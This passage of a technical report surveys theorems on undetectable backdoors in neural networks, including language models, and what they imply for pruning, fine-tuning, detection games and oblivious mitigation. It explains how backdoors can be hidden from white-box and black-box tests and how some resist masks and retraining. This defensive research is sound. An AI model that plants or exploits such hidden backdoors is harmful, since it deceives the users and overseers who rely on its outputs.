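P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every test that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. Negligible means that, as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n. P and Q are statistically indistinguishable if even tests with unlimited computing time have an advantage close to 0. The largest advantage any test can reach is the total variation distance, ½∫|p(M) − q(M)| dM, where p and q are the densities of P and Q. The total variation distance between one toss of a fair coin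 and one toss of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is 0.01.

Two distributions can be far apart statistically and still be computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. For example, an encrypted message looks like random characters to anyone without the key, although a computer with unlimited time could try every key and read it. Most of the theorems below are about backdoors hidden in this way.

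It also matters whether the test has white-box access, as a pruning rule does, or black-box access, meaning it can only run the model on inputs of its choice.

### Four theorems and the networks they cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved the first results of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their black-box theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a supplier can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient black-box test detects. The backdoor uses digital signatures, so only the holder of a secret key can produce triggered inputs, and seeing many of them does not help anyone else make a new one. Even with all the weights, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input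 on which the backdoored and original models disagree. However, someone who reads the weights may notice the network's signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

Their white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and a trained output layer. For a version with cosine units, known as random Fourier features, the theorem assumes that certain problems about short vectors in high-dimensional lattices are hard, as post-quantum cryptography also does. Under this assumption, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The supplier tampers only with the random numbers, so it can run the prescribed training on the prescribed data. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who sees one triggered input and its original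 can subtract one from the other and reuse the difference on any input.

Suppose a training method produced only robust networks, whose answers no small change to the input could flip. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a dishonest supplier could still deliver a network that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though for every input some small change flips the answer.

They left open whether one backdoor could be both white-box undetectable and impossible for others to copy. They doubted that the known guarantees for obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals little, were strong enough. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, achieved both properties by assuming that even honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before release, to protect trade secrets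 and training data. They use a type of obfuscation for which no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. If this type of obfuscation and one-way functions exist, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor with both properties after any training procedure. The paper extends the undetectability result to language models, assuming a secret code can be hidden in the wording of a prompt, for example in a pattern of typos.

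Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and the theorem covers only networks that their supplier has obfuscated. A buyer could refuse obfuscated networks.

The next result concerns networks that people do use. In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, presented an attack on pre-trained image classifiers whose last layers are fully connected, which includes many convolutional networks and vision transformers. They prove that detecting their backdoor is at least as hard as a statistical problem called Sparse PCA (sparse principal component analysis). In this problem, someone receives t samples, each a list of d numbers, and has to decide which of two distributions they came from:

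N(0, I) or N(0, I + θ · vvᵀ)

In the first distribution, all d numbers are independent and have variance 1. In the second, the variance is 1 + θ along one secret direction v and 1 in all directions at right angles to it. The vector v has length 1 and only k non-zero entries. Researchers believe that no polynomial-time test can decide with a constant advantage if k is at most about √d and θ is small compared with

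k · √(log d / t)

This limit comes from the error in estimating variances. If the k non-zero entries of v are equally large, each of these k coordinates has variance 1 + θ/k, and the others have variance 1. A variance estimated from t samples is off by about 1/√t, and the largest of d such errors is about √(log d / t). A test that examines the coordinates one at a time therefore works only if θ/k is larger than that. The assumption is that no efficient test does much better. Trying every possible set of positions for the non-zero entries is infeasible, since there are more than 10³⁸ of them for d = 512 and k = 22. The main evidence for the assumption is that an efficient test that did much better would also solve the planted clique problem, which is to find out whether a random network contains a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other. Many people have tried to solve that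 problem efficiently when the group is smaller than the square root of the number of nodes, and none has succeeded.

In the attack, each sample corresponds to the incoming weights of one unit in a fully connected layer, and each coordinate corresponds to a unit in the previous layer. Examining the coordinates one at a time therefore means scoring each unit in the previous layer by its outgoing weights, which is very close to what many pruning rules do.

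Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored network with a clean reference model, which they make by adding random noise to the original network. They prove that the reference gives the same answers as the original wherever the original's top class leads by a large enough margin. Their main theorem is that, if Sparse PCA is computationally hard, every efficient white-box test's advantage in distinguishing the reference from the backdoored network goes to 0 as the layers get wider, even if the test knows the original weights and the method of attack.

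They tested the attack on three network designs and three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 (a standard larger one) and 99.6% for a vision transformer. On house numbers and German traffic signs, it was between 60.8% and 95.5%, and for traffic signs it varied a lot from run to run. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12. That figure exaggerates their performance because it counts every difference as positive, although in 6 of the 27 comparisons the detector flagged the clean networks more often than the backdoored ones. Counting those differences as negative gives a mean of about 0.05. Each comparison used only ten networks of each kind, so a single comparison is weak evidence. The two largest differences, both 0.5, came from the same detector.

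Two months later, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result that does not depend on the tester's computing power. It applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix that turns n input numbers into m, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
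- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

For such networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so no test can distinguish them with a much larger advantage. A simple test that sums the squares of the first layer's weights reaches an advantage of this order.

This backdoor lets whoever holds its key change any input considerably and get almost the same output, whereas the other backdoors in this report send inputs to a chosen label. In a system that compares images by their outputs, an altered image would then match the original. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Goldwasser and colleagues had not compared what attackers can do with and without the key, and Bogdanov and colleagues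 point out that in the cosine network an efficient attacker without the key can do better than one with it.

The constraints exclude many networks. A classifier with ten output classes normally has to compress its data somewhere after the first layer, which the second constraint forbids. Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration network therefore computes a description of each image and leaves the classification to a separate step. The network is also small, with n = 784 and m = 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57, which would be a large advantage. In separate experiments with a single layer, the backdoor's owner could find pairs about a billion times closer than three standard algorithms could, but the researchers note that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically hidden. They think it plausible that such backdoors stay hidden from efficient tests, and leave the question open.

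### The consequence for pruning

None of these papers works out what the theorems mean for pruning rules, but the step is short. Let D be any pruning rule that runs in polynomial time. Let M₀ be a clean reference model and M₁ a backdoored one, and suppose that no efficient test can tell them apart with an advantage of more than ε. If some efficient test T could tell the pruned models D(M₁) and D(M₀) apart with a larger advantage, then "prune first, then apply T" would be an efficient test for the unpruned models with the same advantage. This would contradict the assumption, so for every efficient test T

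advantage of T between D(M₁) and D(M₀) ≤ ε

The same holds for everything the rule calculates, including the scores, the mask and the number of units removed. If backdoored networks tended to have an outlier among their scores and clean ones did not, looking for the outlier would be an efficient test, and no such test exists for these backdoors. An efficient rule therefore cannot visibly single out the backdoor.

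This limits pruning rules that rarely change clean models. If ε is 0.01 and a rule leaves 99% of clean reference models unchanged, it also leaves at least 98% of the backdoored models unchanged, with their backdoors still working. The same limit applies to clean accuracy, so if the clean reference models average 90% after pruning, the backdoored models average between 89% and 91%.

Attack success is different because the test does not have the trigger, so a pruning rule might remove the backdoor without anyone but the attacker being able to notice. But the changes that remove it must look like those the rule makes to clean models. Suppose a backdoor signal arrives in equal parts through 22 of a layer's 512 units, and the rule deletes 51 units, choosing these 22 no more often than the others. On average it deletes 2.2 of them, and about 90% of the signal remains. To halve the signal, the rule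 would have to delete half the layer, and do the same to clean networks.

The rules in the earlier table of methods lost accuracy on clean networks as a side effect of looking for a few conspicuous units. Against an undetectable backdoor, a rule can work only by making the kind of changes that cause this loss. A proof that it works would have to show that it removes the backdoor without finding it, or restrict the attacker, as in a game where the trigger is random.

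How widely this inference applies depends on the theorem behind it. For the random-feature networks of Goldwasser and colleagues, the clean reference is the honestly trained network. The same is true for the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, where the inference also covers pruning rules with unlimited computing time. For Kalavasis and colleagues the reference is an obfuscated network, and for Choudhary and colleagues it is a noisy copy.

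The black-box theorem does not generally restrict rules that read the weights, but it does affect those that first search for a trigger. Dunnett and colleagues, for instance, search for changes to the input that make the network switch its answer. Against a signature-based backdoor, an efficient search would find only inputs on which the original network gives the same answer as the backdoored one. The rule would then prune the network to resist changes that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

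### How far the theorems reach

The theorems describe what happens as networks grow and give no number for a network of a particular size. The result of Choudhary and colleagues is the weakest in this respect. It shows that an efficient test's advantage goes to 0, but possibly very slowly, because the planted clique conjecture gives no rate. Goldwasser and colleagues and Kalavasis and colleagues prove the much stronger statement that the advantage is negligible.

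On CIFAR-10, Choudhary and colleagues report an average clean accuracy of 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points) for their backdoored ResNet-18 networks and 86.8% (standard deviation 0.6 points) for the noisy references. If both are roughly normally distributed, a test that rejects every network below 85% would flag about 94% of the backdoored ones and almost none of the references. This test is efficient, and their threat model allows it because the defender has access to the data. It does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that these networks are still far from the limit the theorem describes. For the vision transformer, the accuracy gap was only 0.2 points, which is about the sampling error of a test on 10,000 images.

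Another limit is that Choudhary and colleagues constructed the clean reference themselves. They argue that this does not weaken the result, because whether a network has a backdoor depends only on its answers. The reference gives the same answers as an honest network, so any sound detector must accept it. This argument works for a detector that has to be right about every network, but a buyer can use a stricter test. Honest suppliers do not normally add this kind of noise to their final layers. If the noise leaves a recognisable mark, the buyer could reject both the backdoored network and the reference without rejecting honest suppliers' networks. The theorem does not rule out such a test. The proof that the reference gives the same answers also covers only inputs that the original network classifies by a clear margin. In the experiments, the two networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

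All four results concern a supplier who controls the weights or the random numbers, so they don't cover a company that trains its own models on public data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data alone would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, since statistical defences can detect the traces it leaves, although Qi and colleagues showed how faint those traces can be.

Finally, an undetectable backdoor can still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the fully connected layers of their backdoored networks on 390 to 730 clean images. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The first column of numbers is the rate at which the trigger fools the original, clean network.

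| Dataset | Network | Clean network | Backdoored | After 20 rounds of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 0.3 | 99.5 | above 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 18.6 | 99.6 | above 99 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 28.6 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
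| German traffic signs | Small convolutional | 11.6 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Fine-tuning reduced the average from 83% to about 51%. It nearly eliminated the backdoor in two cases and did almost nothing in three. A defender could not tell which case she was in, because clean accuracy recovered quickly either way. The small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one round, close to the original 80.2%, while the backdoor kept working. The defender also had an advantage, since she retrained exactly the layers that the attack had changed. Choudhary and colleagues did not test any pruning rule.

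Some backdoors can resist fine-tuning completely. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network, making it modestly larger, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights, whatever the loss. They do not show that this is possible for their white-box undetectable backdoors. A buyer who fine-tuned such a network would also notice that its weights had not changed.

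The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues resists every pruning mask, even one chosen by somebody who knows the secret vector z that its owner adds to the input. This follows from their proof, although they do not discuss it. Every unit in the first layer responds to z with almost 0, and deleting some of these units does not change how the others respond. In the later layers, multiplying a unit's weights by a mask entry between 0 and 1 never increases how much the layer magnifies a difference. The bound on the difference between the outputs for an input x and for x + z therefore holds for every mask.

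## A game in which defence can be proved possible

The impossibility theorems apply to a defender who must judge a whole network. She may do better by waiting until the network receives an input and judging only that input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* models this problem as a game and proves, up to a constant factor, how often the defender can win. The attacker knows the defender's method and may change the network in any way, including by editing the weights directly. The attacker's only restriction is that the trigger is drawn at random.

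### The moves

The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1, such as "is this a stop sign?". It also fixes a class F of allowed functions, for instance everything that networks of one design can compute. A round has four moves:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution P over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from P produces the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from P.
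4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives. She gets either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, and she must accept the first and reject the second.

A trigger in this game is one complete input, like a single photograph, whereas a yellow square works on many photographs.

The defender sees the full description of the function she receives, and she can draw more inputs from P and compute the function's answers on them. If she receives f*, she never sees f. If the attacker breaks the rule in the third move, the defender wins automatically. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if one detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for random guessing.

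### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose two networks differ only on stop signs with a yellow square. Either could be the original, and comparing the two functions does not show which one is. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a shorter account by the group that designed the game, makes this point more generally. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they disagree.

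The paper gives an example in which the defender fails even though the trigger x* is random, because the attacker chooses f after seeing it. The inputs are strings of 20 bits, all equally likely. For each string a, the class F contains one function, the spike at a, which is 1 on a and 0 on every other string. The attacker picks f as the spike at x* and f* as the spike at some other random string. These two functions differ on only two of about a million strings.

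In both the normal and the triggered case, the defender receives a spike at a random place and a random input. After a small adjustment for the rare event that the two random strings coincide, the cases have exactly the same distribution, so no amount of computing power helps her tell them apart. The attacker cheats by putting the odd behaviour into the original function and then taking it out.

The same class is easy to defend if the attacker must commit to f, the spike at some string a, before x* is drawn. The drawn string x* almost certainly differs from a, and then the only function in F that differs from f at x* is the spike at x*. The defender therefore rejects whenever the function gives 1 on her input. She is wrong only if a random string equals a, which has a chance of about one in a million.

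Khaddaj and colleagues argued that a defender needs some assumption to tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. In this game, the assumption is that the original function was fixed before anyone knew the trigger.

### VC dimension and the main theorem

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class gives those labels. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures flexibility as the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

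The functions on the number line that give 1 to every number above some threshold, and 0 to the rest, have VC dimension 1. They shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. Functions that give 1 only inside an interval have VC dimension 2. The class of spikes, like the class of threshold functions, has VC dimension 1, since no spike gives 1 on two strings. So a small VC dimension doesn't protect a defender if the attacker may choose f after seeing the trigger.

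Write d for the VC dimension of F. The main theorem is that, with unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The full proof gives the constants. The attacker can always make the defender fail with probability at least ½(d − 1)ε, until that reaches one half, and a good defender fails with probability at most 15dε. For d = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, the product d · ε is 0.001, so the best defender fails in between 0.05% and 1.5% of rounds.

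### The attacker's half of the proof

The attacker chooses d inputs that F shatters and sets one of them, s, aside. Each of the others gets probability ε, and s gets the rest. In the example, 9,999 inputs have probability 10⁻⁷ each, or about 0.001 in total. For f, the attacker picks a random labelling of the 9,999 inputs and gives s the label 0. F contains such a function because it shatters the d inputs.

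If the trigger is one of the 9,999 inputs, the attacker flips that input's label and changes nothing else, which is allowed because the input has probability only ε. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so the defender learns nothing from f* and can only guess. If the trigger is s, the attacker gives up the round. The defender therefore loses half of the 0.1% of rounds in which the trigger is not s.

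### The defender's half

The defender tries to predict the original function's output on her input x′. She rejects if her prediction differs from the output of the function she was given.

She draws m − 1 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and predicts the label of x′ from these examples. A classical algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an average error of at most d/m for any class and any distribution. More examples improve the prediction, but if the suspect function is f*, they also raise the chance that f* and f disagree on one of them. The proof sets m to about 1/(5ε), which keeps that chance at or below 20%. In the example, m is 2 million and the prediction error is at most 0.5%.

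A 20% risk is too high for a single prediction, so she repeats the procedure r times with new examples and takes a majority vote. The chance that bad examples spoil a quarter or more of the votes is at most e^(−r/200), or about 0.1% for 1,400 votes. Repetition does not remove the other source of error, because x′ stays the same and a hard input may make every vote wrong. But if the votes are wrong 0.5% of the time on average, at most 1% of inputs can make at least half of them wrong, and at most 2% can make at least a quarter wrong. Averaging the normal case (1%) and the triggered case (2%) gives the 1.5% above.

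The last step works only if the trigger x* is random, because an attacker who could choose x* would pick one of the few inputs on which the votes are wrong anyway.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, had used this voting argument against an attacker who knows the test input and replaces a share η of the training examples. They proved that the lowest achievable error is about d · η, up to a constant, if some function in the class fits the clean data perfectly. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that without a perfect fit the unavoidable extra error rises to about √(d · η). If d · η is 0.001, that is about 3% instead of 0.1%. The game guarantees a perfect fit because f belongs to F. A buyer whose replacement models have a different design from the supplier's loses that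 guarantee, and her error would probably be closer to the higher rate.

### A defence that starts from the given function

The voting defence is expensive, with 1,400 votes of 2 million examples each in the example. It also throws the suspect function away, whereas pruning modifies it. An appendix to the paper describes an alternative that stays closer to pruning. The defender picks a random function h from F, with probability proportional to

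π(h) · exp(−m · (share of inputs on which h and the suspect function disagree))

where π is a set of starting weights that she fixes in advance. She rejects if h and the suspect function give different answers on her input.

Replacing f by f* changes each disagreement share by at most ε, so it changes the probability of picking any given h by a factor of at most e^(2mε), which is about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. The backdoor can therefore make a wrong prediction on x* at most about 7.4 times as likely as with the clean function. For suitable starting weights, the probability of failure is at most d · ε · log(1/(d · ε)), up to a constant, which is only slightly worse than with voting.

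One random draw replaces all the votes, and the paper suggests approximating it by adding random noise to the suspect network's weights. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a detector of this general kind. The detector samples many sets of weights near the given ones and measures whether the loss on a new input rises and falls together with the losses on a few trusted examples. An input is suspicious if its loss moves independently of theirs. On the combined score that Wu and colleagues use, the method averaged 0.93 over seven attacks and four image datasets, against 0.83 for the next best method.

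The proof about the game doesn't cover this detector. Keenan and colleagues justify the detector by arguing that a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact must depend on directions in which the weights can change without affecting clean predictions. This is plausible, and they observed it in a small model, but an attacker who knows the method would try to build a backdoor that violates it.

### Defenders with limited time

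The prediction algorithm in the proof takes exponential time, so the theorem doesn't show that a real defender could win. The paper therefore also studies defenders who must finish in polynomial time, against attackers whose ε is smaller than some fixed inverse polynomial.

Many classes have an efficient learning algorithm, which takes random labelled examples and finds, in polynomial time, a function that is almost always right. For these classes, the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable.

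The converse is false, because some classes can be defended but not learned efficiently. One example is a class of 2ⁿ functions on n-bit strings, whose values are set at random in a table that every program can consult. No program can learn such a function efficiently, because its value on one string is unrelated to its values on others. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all strings, so the attacker has no f* close to f, and the defender wins by accepting every input. The paper calls this example contrived and leaves open whether a more natural class can be defended but not learned efficiently.

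| Class of functions | Efficient learning | Efficient defence |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ random functions | Impossible | Possible |
| Small decision trees, all inputs equally likely | Unknown from random examples alone | Possible in one evaluation |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth | Impossible if discrete cube roots are hard to compute | Open |
| Circuits of polynomial size | Impossible under the assumptions in the next column | Impossible if one-way functions and obfuscation exist |

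The last row matters most for neural networks, which can compute roughly what circuits can. In the proof for that row, f is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. To make f*, the attacker uses a punctured key, which gives the right output everywhere except on x* and reveals nothing about the right output there. The attacker writes the wrong output for x* into the program and obfuscates the result.

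We can show that an efficient defender cannot tell f from f* by using a third program, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer for x*. This program always gives the same outputs as f, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored answer for x*, and an efficient defender who has only the punctured key cannot tell which answer is right. Such a defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would win almost every round, because f and f* differ on only one of the 2ⁿ strings.

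An attacker who can only poison data can't write such a program into the network. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a training procedure that installs a backdoor through the labels of poisoned examples is itself an efficient way to learn the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

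Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on the number in one secret position, the backdoored models separated triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both the models and the defenders stayed at chance. The argument assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which defenders usually lack. It also does not cover poisoners who hide information in the images rather than in the labels.

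### A score that comes with a proof

The paper comes closest to a theorem about a pruning score in its result for decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf with the answer 0 or 1. The defender runs the tree once on her input, counts how many different bits it checked, and rejects if the count is too high.

If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. The functions f and f* disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a share ε of the total. This is possible only if at least one of the two leaves is deep. The leaf in f is probably not deep, since a tree with s leaves sends at most a share δ of its inputs to leaves that each receive less than δ/s. If so, the deep leaf must be in f*. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the defender rejects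 inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more, and the proof requires ε to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

The proof for this score covers every way of writing the backdoored function as a tree of the allowed size, so rearranging the tree doesn't help the attacker. The average activation used in Fine-Pruning has no such proof.

For slightly richer functions, the same idea runs into the problem of rescaled and split units. Let f output 1 when the last two of n bits are both 1. Let f* do the same, but also output 1 on the string whose only 0 is in the last place. The obvious formula for f* includes a check that the first n − 1 bits are all 1. This check succeeds on only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, so a search for rarely active parts would find it. But the paper gives another formula for f* in which, on random inputs, every logical gate receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so that search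 finds nothing.

### What a game for pruning would have to specify

The detection game ends with a verdict on one input, while a pruning defender has to return a network that works on all later inputs. The voting defender predicts the output of f, so her vote could replace the suspect network. But the vote comes from newly trained models, and the proof does not show that any mask on the old weights could give the same predictions. In a contrasting model, where nature chooses the task, the defender must return a repaired network.

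Real attackers also choose their triggers. The yellow square is useful because the attacker can stick it on any stop sign, and photographs of stop signs with yellow squares are almost absent from ordinary data. The theorem bounds the defender's errors on inputs drawn from P, so it doesn't cover how a relearned network classifies a stickered sign. The Alignment Research Center doubts that voting would work against non-random triggers, because the defence works by resampling until it has avoided the trigger.

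The size of real networks is another obstacle. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of a network with W weights in L layers is of the order of W · L · log W, as long as L is much smaller than W. For 11 million weights and 18 layers, this is several billion. To guarantee at most 1% failures with d = 4 billion, ε must be below about one input in six trillion. The Alignment Research Center uses the number of weights as a rough figure for d, which would allow one input in 16 billion, but each vote would then need more than 3 billion examples. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than these bounds require, so voting may work much better in practice, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

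A pruning game might begin with a supplier handing over weights w. The defender sees w and n clean images, returns a mask, and wins if OK(D, A) holds for the masked network. Proving anything about this game would first require assuming that a good mask exists, because the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues survives every mask. The defender cannot check that assumption, so any guarantee would be conditional.

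The order of moves causes a subtler problem, because the voting proof needs a class of functions that is fixed before the trigger is drawn. Here the supplier chooses the weights, and with them the class, after seeing the trigger, and could choose weights whose sub-networks mislead the vote on exactly that input. If the class were fixed, the proof would allow ε to be as large as one input in seven million for a network like Wu and Wang's. A class of N functions with yes-or-no outputs can shatter at most log₂ N inputs, so the network's 2⁴⁸¹⁰ sub-networks have a VC dimension of at most 4,810. But if the supplier had to commit to the weights before the draw, it would have no chance to plant a backdoor for that trigger.

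The rules must also state which triggers the defence has to resist. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that standard defences can reduce the original trigger's success rate to chance while other triggers still activate the backdoor. A defender who wins against x* alone might therefore have repaired very little. The game could draw the trigger at random from a public family, such as all small patches in all positions, and require the masked network to resist nearly all of them. This would keep the randomness that makes a proof possible, but a real supplier can choose the patch that the mask handles worst.

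Finally, if the attacker is to choose the trigger, another assumption has to replace its randomness. The Alignment Research Center proposes several. The original function could come from a dataset of which the attacker may alter only a fraction, which suits a company that trains on public data. The trigger could have to satisfy a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or the attacker could have limited computing power. For the buyer of a finished network, the most relevant proposal is to give the defender a record of the attacker's computation. The buyer would then need the supplier's complete training log and a way to tell that it is genuine.

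## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A guarantee can also replace the assumption of a random trigger with an assumption about the task. After proving that undetectable backdoors exist, Goldwasser and colleagues called for provable ways to limit the harm without detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, provides such methods for a few kinds of task. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own mistakes.

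### A calculator that makes mistakes

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo 10,000, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 10,000. On 15% of inputs, scattered at random, it gives a wrong answer. A user wants to know 595 + 1431 and worries that this sum is one of the faulty ones. She draws a random number u and makes three calls to P:

a = P(595 + u), b = P(1431 − u), answer = P(a + b)

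For u = 3,000 the correct results are 3,595, 8,431 and 2,026. The random number cancels out, and she never asks for 595 + 1,431 directly. Each call errs about 15% of the time, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. She then repeats the procedure with new values of u and takes the majority answer. In the worst case, 101 repeats reduce the error to about 16% and 541 to about 1%, though she still doesn't know which sums are faulty.

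A malicious programmer would choose where to put the errors rather than scatter them at random. Making every sum that starts with 595 wrong, for example, affects only one input in 10,000 but makes the first call fail for every u. To withstand this, the defender has to choose her questions so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random choice from all the program's possible inputs, whatever she wants to know.

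### What counts as a clean result

Let f be the suspect model. The defender's procedure, called a mitigator, can query f and may also use clean labelled samples. In full, the paper's definition of a secure mitigator is:

for every task in a stated family, there is a distribution G of clean models such that, for every f with an error rate of at most ε₀, the mitigator's output is distributed almost exactly like a draw from G and has an error rate of at most ε₁

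"Almost exactly" can mean that the total variation distance is negligible in a security parameter s, which the defender sets. The distribution G may depend on the task but not on f, since otherwise a mitigator that returned f unchanged would qualify. The paper calls this kind of mitigation canonicalisation, because the mitigator replaces whichever accurate model the supplier picked with a standard one. G could, for example, be the distribution of models the defender would get by training honestly herself.

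*Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann's (2026) notes on a lecture by Vafa, defines security through a simulator, an algorithm that has access to data from the task but not to the suspect model. If the simulator's outputs have nearly the same distribution as the mitigator's, the supplier's choices can have had almost no effect on the mitigator's outputs. The definition also requires mitigation to use far fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a replacement.

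Under this definition, a trigger that fools a model drawn from G with probability p can still fool the mitigated model with probability up to p plus a negligible amount, so the attack success rate need not be zero. For example, the trigger that Choudhary and colleagues built for a vision transformer fooled the clean version 18.6% of the time, and secure mitigation could leave a similar rate. To get OK(D, A) with a small α, the defender would also need to show that honest models resist the trigger.

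### An assumption the supplier cannot break

The defender can measure the error rate of f before she starts, using on the order of 1/ε₀² clean samples. She has to assume the structure of the task, but the supplier of the network cannot change that structure, since it has no influence over, for example, which signs are stop signs.

The main difference from the conditional guarantees for pruning is that this guarantee covers every sufficiently accurate f, including networks with hand-edited weights or undetectable backdoors. Fine-Pruning works if the backdoor is in silent units, but the supplier can put it elsewhere. The methods here only query f, so rescaling or splitting its units has no effect on them. In the game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the attacker chose the task and the trigger was random, whereas here the attacker may choose the input but not the task.

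The assumption can still be false, and the defender often cannot check it. Her clean samples must also come from a source the supplier does not control.

### Rebuilding the whole model

A global mitigator returns a complete new model. The paper constructs one for tasks whose inputs are strings of n values, each +1 or −1, with all strings equally likely. For a set S of positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the values of x in those positions. Any function of such strings can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities:

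f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · χ_S(x)

The weights f̂(S) are called Fourier coefficients. The majority vote of three values, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either 0 or at least τ in size, so the majority vote is ½-heavy. The assumption about the task is that the true labels are close to some τ-heavy function. The mitigator then works in three steps:

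1. It queries f with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a classical search method, to list the parities with large coefficients in f. The list contains every coefficient of size at least 2τ/3 and none below τ/2.
2. For each listed parity, it estimates a new coefficient from the clean samples, as the average of χ_S(x) · y over the samples (x, y).
3. It returns the sum of the listed parities with the new coefficients.

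The suspect model f is used only to choose the list of coefficients, and the proof shows that every sufficiently accurate f gives the same list. Suppose that f and the heavy function both have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)². Then each coefficient of f is within τ/3 of its true value. For the majority vote, a supplier can therefore move each coefficient by at most 1/6. The four true coefficients stay at or above 1/3 in magnitude and all the others stay at or below 1/6, so a cut-off between 1/4 and 1/3 always separates them. The new coefficients come from clean data, so the output doesn't depend on f, apart from a negligible chance that the search fails.

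The method requires f to be very accurate. With yes-or-no labels, the error rate of f must be at most (τ/12)², and the output's error rate can be about four times that limit. No coefficient of a yes-or-no function is larger than 1, so the limit is never above 1/144, or about 0.7%, whereas the backdoored traffic-sign network misread 10.7% of ordinary signs. Some limit of this kind is necessary, because a supplier allowed an error of τ² can delete a real coefficient, and the list then depends on which one it deleted.

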